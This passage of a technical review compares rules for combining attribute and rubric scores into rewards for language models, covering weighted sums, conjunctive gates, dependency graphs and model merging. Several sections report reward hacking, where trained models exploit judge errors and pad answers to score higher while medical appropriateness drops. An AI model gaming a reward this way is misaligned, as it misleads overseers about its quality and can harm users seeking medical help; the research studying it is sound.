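*Multi-Head ProbeRM* uses the simplest rule, an equal average of five scores. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy across four benchmarks of 66.0% for a smaller version and 68.1% for a larger one, compared with 60.0% for ArmoRM. This lead can't be attributed to the equal weights, because ProbeRM and ArmoRM also have different underlying language models, training data and attributes.

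In another test, the researchers replaced the five heads with one that predicts the average of the five scores directly. Accuracy fell slightly, to 65.9% and 67.0%. Both versions predict the same equally weighted average, so the test doesn't show whether averaging is better than other ways of combining the scores. The main experiments include no other way.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. A language model damaged one quality at a time in 200 good responses, and human reviewers corrected the edits. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by an average of 0.15 points, while damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the score for following instructions by 0.86. The clarity edits may have been more severe, but if they weren't, an equally weighted average penalizes confusing writing far more than false claims.

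*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, fitted the weights instead. It asked 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then separately on 87 attributes. A logistic regression for each model estimated how strongly each attribute influenced its overall choices. The models agreed more often about attributes than about which response was better overall. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons where both made a clear judgment. Agreement was lower on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64%).

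A small human study had a similar result. Seven people compared 21 pairs chosen because language models disagreed about them. They agreed with one another on 93% of attribute comparisons but only 58% of overall choices, so much of their disagreement seems to come from how they weighted or combined the attributes rather than how they perceived them.

Cao and colleagues then kept each model's attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to reference labels, which came from people, other language models or benchmarks. Average agreement with labels left out of the fitting rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For four of the models, they compared this reweighting with fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself:

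| Model | Original | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

The weighted sum outperformed fine-tuning in every case when labels were few, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four models when all the labels were used. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single set of weights per data source can't capture trade-offs that depend on the prompt or on other attributes. But fine-tuning can also change how a model represents the attributes, so its advantage isn't clear evidence of interactions. They leave interactions to future work.

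Such work would need data on how much of an attribute each response has. The models recorded only which response had more. In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer a warm answer to a plain one, but only 38% prefer a detailed, warm answer to one that is merely detailed. Both comparisons produce the same record, that one response is warmer and the two are equally detailed. No rule, however flexible, could predict both results from that record alone. Finding the interaction requires knowing how detailed each response is.

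### Rubrics with nested criteria

In October 2026, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, reported that more elaborate ways of combining rubric scores brought little gain. They took criteria that experts had written and arranged them in a tree, with related criteria grouped under broader headings. They compared a flat weighted sum with a sum that works up through the tree, each with and without a reweighting scheme from earlier research. The criteria and the verdicts on them stayed the same, and accuracy is the share of response pairs that each method ranked correctly:

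| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Nested | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat, reweighted | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Nested, reweighted | 72.5% | 71.3% |

This is weaker evidence for adding up scores than it seems, because all four methods are weighted sums. Nesting weighted averages only changes the weights. If accuracy has 60% of the total weight and contains two equally weighted criteria, each criterion has 30% of the total, as it could in a flat rubric. The experiment supports Dawes's finding that the exact weights often matter little, but it didn't test a rule that uses the lowest score, multiplies scores, rejects a response that fails any one criterion, or learns a nonlinear combination from data.

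Other research on rubrics has a similar gap. In their overview of existing methods, Fan and colleagues say the usual nonlinear alternatives transform each criterion's score before adding the scores together. For example, some methods replace a yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion. These methods change the curve for each criterion but still add the results.

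### Measuring interactions inside a fitted reward model

A flexible reward model may have learned interactions that nobody specified. To find them, a researcher can vary two attributes, record the reward for every combination, and subtract the part that a sum can explain. Suppose a reward model gives nine versions of an answer these rewards, with the remainder after subtraction in brackets:

| | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
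|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | 0 (−1) | 3 (−1) | 6 (+2) |
| **Medium** | 3 (−1) | 6 (−1) | 9 (+2) |
| **Full** | 6 (+2) | 9 (+2) | 3 (−4) |

The remainder, or residual, is

residual = reward − row average − column average + overall average

For the full, warm answer, the residual is 3 − 6 − 6 + 5 = −4. If the rewards were a sum of separate effects for length and tone, all nine residuals would be zero. Here, the residuals account for half of the variance in the rewards.

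The residuals show how large the interaction is but not which answer causes it. Eight of the nine rewards fit a sum exactly, and the exception is the full, warm answer, which would get 12 if it followed the same pattern. Its low reward still makes every residual nonzero because it changes the averages that the calculation subtracts.

In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) used this test on rewards inferred from the paths of 26 visitors through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. They fitted several formulas for how rewarding each spot in the room was, based mainly on its distances from the exhibits. For a pair of exhibits, they varied the two distances, held everything else at its median, and calculated the residuals.

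They also summarized each pair in a single number:

R(high, high) − R(high, low) − R(low, high) + R(low, low)

This is the interaction from the earlier example with four answers. In the table above, the four corners give 3 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −9. This number is quick to calculate but misses interactions that occur only at middle levels. For example, it would be zero if only the medium, neutral answer departed from the additive pattern.

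In the residual test, only the formulas based on distance in a curved, hyperbolic space had clear residuals. The linear formula and the one based on ordinary squared distance are additive, so their residuals had to be zero. A hyperbolic formula produces interactions for almost any setting of its parameters, so finding interactions in the fitted model is not evidence that the visitors' preferences had them.

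Rusu and colleagues looked for that evidence in the visitors' paths. For each pair of exhibits, they measured whether visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. Across the 78 pairs, this measure correlated at 0.52 with the interactions in their best-performing model, and the relationship remained after they controlled for the distance between exhibits. The linear formula showed no such relationship. The evidence is limited because there were only 26 visitors, and people may visit two exhibits for reasons other than an interaction in their preferences.

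A developer applying the test to a reward model for text would need versions of a response that differ only in the two chosen attributes, and writing them carries the usual risk of changing something else by accident. If the model adds up attribute scores, any residual must come from the scorers, because the sum has no interactions. A residual from a model that takes the text directly as input may reflect people's real preferences or an error in how the model processes the text. Asking people to compare the same versions would help distinguish these two causes.

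### Leaving combinations out of the data

The most direct test would be to remove every example of a combination from the preference data, fit the reward model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts judgments of the removed examples. Mahajan and colleagues held out combinations in the same way to test classifiers, as did Camposampiero and colleagues for models that recognize attributes in images. We know of no such study on a reward model.

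*RMGAP* (2026) describes the generalization of reward models as largely unexplored and introduces a benchmark of 1,097 cases to test whether these models adapt to different users' preferences. The benchmark varies what the user wants but doesn't withhold combinations of attributes from training.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. The researchers trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback. A measure of how well the training comparisons connect the test responses helped explain the versions' accuracy, beyond what the size of the learned reward differences explained. This fits the earlier result that an additive model can predict only combinations that the judgments connect. But the datasets differ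 in many other ways, and the test doesn't isolate combinations of named attributes.

Existing data would be enough for a first test. A researcher could divide each attribute's scores into high and low, which gives four combinations for each pair of attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and so 180 combinations, which the researcher could leave out one at a time. Each time, they could fit an additive model and a flexible one to the remaining data, then compare each model's error on the omitted combination with its error when the same number of random examples is left out. A much larger error on the omitted combination would mean that accuracy on a random split had overstated how well the model predicts new combinations.

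## What happens when a model is trained to maximize a sum of attributes

Weighted sums and more flexible rules have had similar accuracy on preference data, where the responses are a fixed sample. Training a language model to maximize a weighted sum is a harder test of the sum, because the model learns to produce more of the combinations that the sum overrates, even if they were rare before training.

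In the earlier example, people value a plain answer at 0, a warm one at 1, a detailed one at 2 and a detailed, warm one at 1.5, but the sum predicts 3 for the last. Suppose a language model writes these answers 40%, 29%, 30% and 1% of the time. The sum is then right about 99% of what the model writes. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's behavior drifts from what it was before training. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

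new share of an answer = old share × exp(reward / β) / total

where the total makes the shares add up to 1. A weaker penalty allows more drift:

| KL penalty (β) | Detailed, warm answers | Average value predicted by the sum | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 6% | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.67 |
| None | 100% | 3.00 | 1.50 |

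The predicted value keeps rising. The true value rises at first, because detailed answers also become more common, and then falls as the overrated combination becomes dominant.

Errors in attribute scores can grow in the same way. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a judge's mistakes only add noise when the responses are fixed, but training gives the model an incentive to exploit any systematic mistake. Their judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly on regular responses, but wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time on responses written to fool it.

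In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this growth while training a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

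### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, examines how scores on separate criteria are combined into one reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria. The reward was the usual weighted sum of a judge's verdicts on those criteria. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made the responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

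The researchers then tested the model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using two scores. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores.

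Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses grew to almost four times their original length. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. In a repeat of the experiment, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Appropriateness also dropped for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

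### Why a sum favors easy criteria

The paper's explanation is that a model can make up for a hard criterion with easy ones. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria. The model meets the first, a correct decision about urgency, with probability 0.2. It meets the other two, a reminder to drink fluids and a reminder to rest, with probability 0.9 each. Under a sum, the expected reward is

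(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

and each criterion adds 1/3 per unit of probability. A conjunctive rule gives credit only if the response meets all three. If the model meets them independently, the expected reward is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The urgency decision now adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit of probability, and each reminder adds only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

This can change what the model learns. Suppose a given amount of training could raise either the first probability, for the urgency decision, by 0.03 or the one for the reminder by 0.08. Under the sum, the gains are 0.010 for the urgency decision and 0.027 for the reminder, so improving the reminder raises the score more. Under the conjunctive rule, the gains are 0.024 and 0.014, so improving the urgency decision raises it more.

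The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, applies a conjunctive rule to parts of the rubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of medical care, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. It rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care." A response earns a group's combined weight only if it satisfies the whole description and the failure clause does not apply. The reward is still a sum over the groups.

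Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100. They also tested a version with the same groups but the original wording of the criteria:

| Edit | Sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
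| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A harmless paraphrase changes the reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. The sum clearly rewards mentioning things, and grouping removes that reward. But grouping alone does no better than the sum at penalizing the loss of the key advice, which is the failure the paper emphasizes.

### Length, weights, drift and the judge

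The researchers also trained the model with many variants of the reward. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
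| Sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating of the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| Sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Cutting responses by 42% hardly changed appropriateness, although they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

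Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving formatting no weight didn't help either. *RUBAS* (2026), on training AI agents to act safely, found little difference between fixed weights and weights that a judge chose for each task. Safety differed by at most 3.0 points and usefulness by at most 1.0. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the sum but leaves out criteria at random during training. This may make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit, but it can't correct a wrong combination rule, because with equal weights the average over random subsets is the same as the average over all the criteria.

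When the model was trained on the sum, a weak KL penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point. ProRubric with a moderate penalty was a better compromise than either method alone. It lost 6.1 points of appropriateness and gained 3.9 points of coverage.

A second judge from a different model family, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored the sum-trained model lower than the untrained one (14.4 against 33.7). When the two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. No physician rated the trained models' answers, but on an earlier set of responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

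Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. This is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused part of the loss. The evidence for a conjunctive rule is weaker, because a single overall rating recovered slightly more, and a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well as the original.

Grouping also changes the judge's task to giving one verdict per group, so the judge's errors may have changed along with the rule for combining verdicts. Multiplying the original verdicts within each group would have isolated the effect of that rule. Judges also credit responses that meet only some parts of a criterion, which accounted for 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

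ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Group scores are still summed, so a model can gain by writing more, and ProRubric's responses were more than three times the original length. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of decided pairs.

A simpler method, fine-tuning the model to imitate responses that had scored best out of six on a rubric, did better on these medical measures. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged. Picking the best of six responses exploits a rubric's flaws much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

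### A missing attribute or a wrong rule

Mahmoud and colleagues had already seen a similar reversal and explained it differently. Strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should contain and only 8.6% on errors or things to avoid. Training raised the share of criteria that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to contain, while the share for errors and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. On this view, the rubric leaves out attributes that people care about, so even a perfect rule for combining its attributes could not account for the missing ones.

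The ProRubric experiments support both explanations. Adding one criterion to the sum, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping alone raised it by about as much, and doing both raised it to 43.1. However, the added criterion is nearly the same as what the physician criteria measure, so this test is less independent than the others. It also had a lot of weight, between a sixth and a third of the total.

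Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, had less success with added criteria. They trained a different model on similar medical rubrics and added two criteria to the sum, one requiring everything in the response to be necessary and one requiring everything to be correct. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the model was trained on the original sum. Two criteria of ordinary weight added to a rubric of 30 make up only about 6% of the total, and a long response rarely meets the first one.

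Ryu and colleagues then measured precision directly, as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. They combined it with coverage in a harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The model trained on this reward won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. They also trained a model on the plain average of the two scores:

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision |
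|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 35.7 | 25.5 |
| Plain average of coverage and precision | 26.2 | 55.3 |
| Harmonic mean of coverage and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 |

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the weaker score. At the untrained model's levels, an extra point of coverage raises it by 0.91 and an extra point of precision by 0.21, whereas either raises the plain average by 0.5. This fits the higher coverage in the last row. But the model trained on the harmonic mean also has the better plain average, 42.9 against 40.8, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation. The model trained on the plain average evidently did not maximize that average, at least as the test judge scored its responses. Most of the gain in precision came from including precision in the reward at all.

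### Results outside medicine

The ProRubric researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains. For this test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored responses on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding padding. The figures are changes from the untrained model:

| Domain | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
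| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on a sum therefore doesn't always make answers worse. In science, grouping the criteria or rating them as a whole, without rewriting them, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, so the evidence against summing itself is weaker there. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others 27 to 32, so the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

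Training a model to maximize a sum can also suit some tasks. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the sum-trained model scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. But across seven benchmarks, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the sum-trained model averaged 45.6.

### The cost of requiring everything

When success is rare, a model learns little from a conjunctive rule, which rewards only responses that meet every criterion. In the example with three criteria, a response meets all of them with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. All eight responses to a prompt then fail 24% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those prompts because training compares responses within the group. With 30 criteria, each met 90% of the time, only 4% of responses succeed and all eight fail 71% of the time. If the model never meets one criterion, it gets no reward for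 improving on the others.

When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one group, all eight responses received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets. Appropriateness was the same as with several groups, but coverage was 33.5 instead of 35.0.

Judge errors also matter more under a conjunctive rule than under a sum. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that a sum averages out independent errors across criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria, the variance of the noise in the reward is a tenth of what it is for one. Under a conjunctive rule, a single error can overturn the result. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all of them 86% of the time for three criteria, 60% for ten and 21% for 30. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right about 95.0% of individual criteria, but it was right about every criterion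 for only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each.

### Dependency graphs and gates

Instead of requiring everything, a reward can reduce the credit for a criterion when something it depends on is missing. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* describes a method of this kind, GEAR. A language model first draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

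adjusted score = judge's score × (s + (1 − s) × λ)

where s is the prerequisite's adjusted score and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 when a criterion applies only if another holds. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

If an answer clearly explains the wrong dose, the judge might give it 0.9 for clarity and 0.1 for a correct dose. When a correct dose is a strong prerequisite, the clarity score drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. It would stay at 0.9 in a plain sum and fall to zero under a hard gate.

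The researchers trained two language models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In a blind test, people preferred GEAR's response over the plain sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well responses seemed to follow the rubric, and no medical or legal experts checked the facts. The choice of links in the graph matters, because a graph with random links did slightly worse than the plain sum on the medical benchmark.

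The hard gate's poor result may not apply to gates in general, because this gate was very strict. It kept only 19% of a criterion's credit on average, even when the judge's scores supported both the criterion and its prerequisite. Better wording can also produce part of GEAR's improvement. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the criterion that depends on it and used a plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than halfway to GEAR's 73.3.

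GEAR can reduce a criterion's contribution but can't reverse it. It could remove the credit for warmth in a detailed answer, but it would need a separate penalty for the combination to represent the harm that warmth does there.

Yu and colleagues use a gate based on importance, much as some shoppers screen out products before weighing their features. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met. High scores on additional criteria therefore can't make up for missing an essential one. *Bank-World* (2026) has a similar rule for banking tasks, where failing any mandatory criterion sets the reward to zero.

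Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images and compared their method with a reward that checks only the final answer. The untrained model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. With three different training sets, the model averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 using the final-answer reward, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 using their method. Besides adding the gate, their method changed the criteria, the judge and the scaling of scores. No experiment removed only the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

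### Learning attributes alongside an overall score

Attribute ratings can make a reward model more robust even if nobody adds them up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on the same language model. One learned from people's overall choices between responses, and the other learned to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Both kinds of data shaped the internal representation the heads share.

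The researchers then used the reward model to train another language model and, separately, to pick the best of up to 405 responses. They measured quality with a larger reward model. With an ordinary reward model trained only on overall choices, measured quality rose early in training and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the jointly trained model, both kept rising. Because the researchers measured quality with a model, the experiment doesn't show that people would have seen the same improvement.

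The overall head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads. The benefit therefore seems to come from training the shared representation on attribute ratings, and adding the attribute scores to the reward contributed little. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained the two reward models separately and combined their scores. The combination was worse at picking responses than the overall model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

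Joint training also improved the attribute head. With Mistral-7B as the base, the average of the head's attribute scores reached 79.9% accuracy on RewardBench, up from 66.0% when the head was trained alone. Zhang and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The guarantee covers only the average, so a response could still score poorly on an attribute such as accuracy if it scored well on the others.

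### Merging models trained on separate preferences

Another approach combines trained language models instead of scores. In 2023, Joel Jang and colleagues introduced a method called Personalized Soups. They trained six models, each for one preference, such as concise or thorough answers. For a user who wanted, for example, concise, friendly and expert answers, they averaged the parameters of the three matching models. This way, they could cover eight combinations with six models, without training on any of the combinations.

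The method makes nearly the same assumption as adding the rewards. Under the formula for the KL penalty, training on reward r₁ multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r₁/β), and training on r₂ multiplies it by exp(r₂/β). The geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, equals the result of training on the average of r₁ and r₂. If warmth spoils detailed answers, a model combined this way makes the same mistake as one trained on the sum.

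Averaging parameters only approximates this geometric mean. In 2024, Ruizhe Shi and colleagues instead combined the models' predictions at each step of writing and got higher rewards than by averaging parameters. Those rewards were themselves combinations of separate scores, so the improvement doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting answers.
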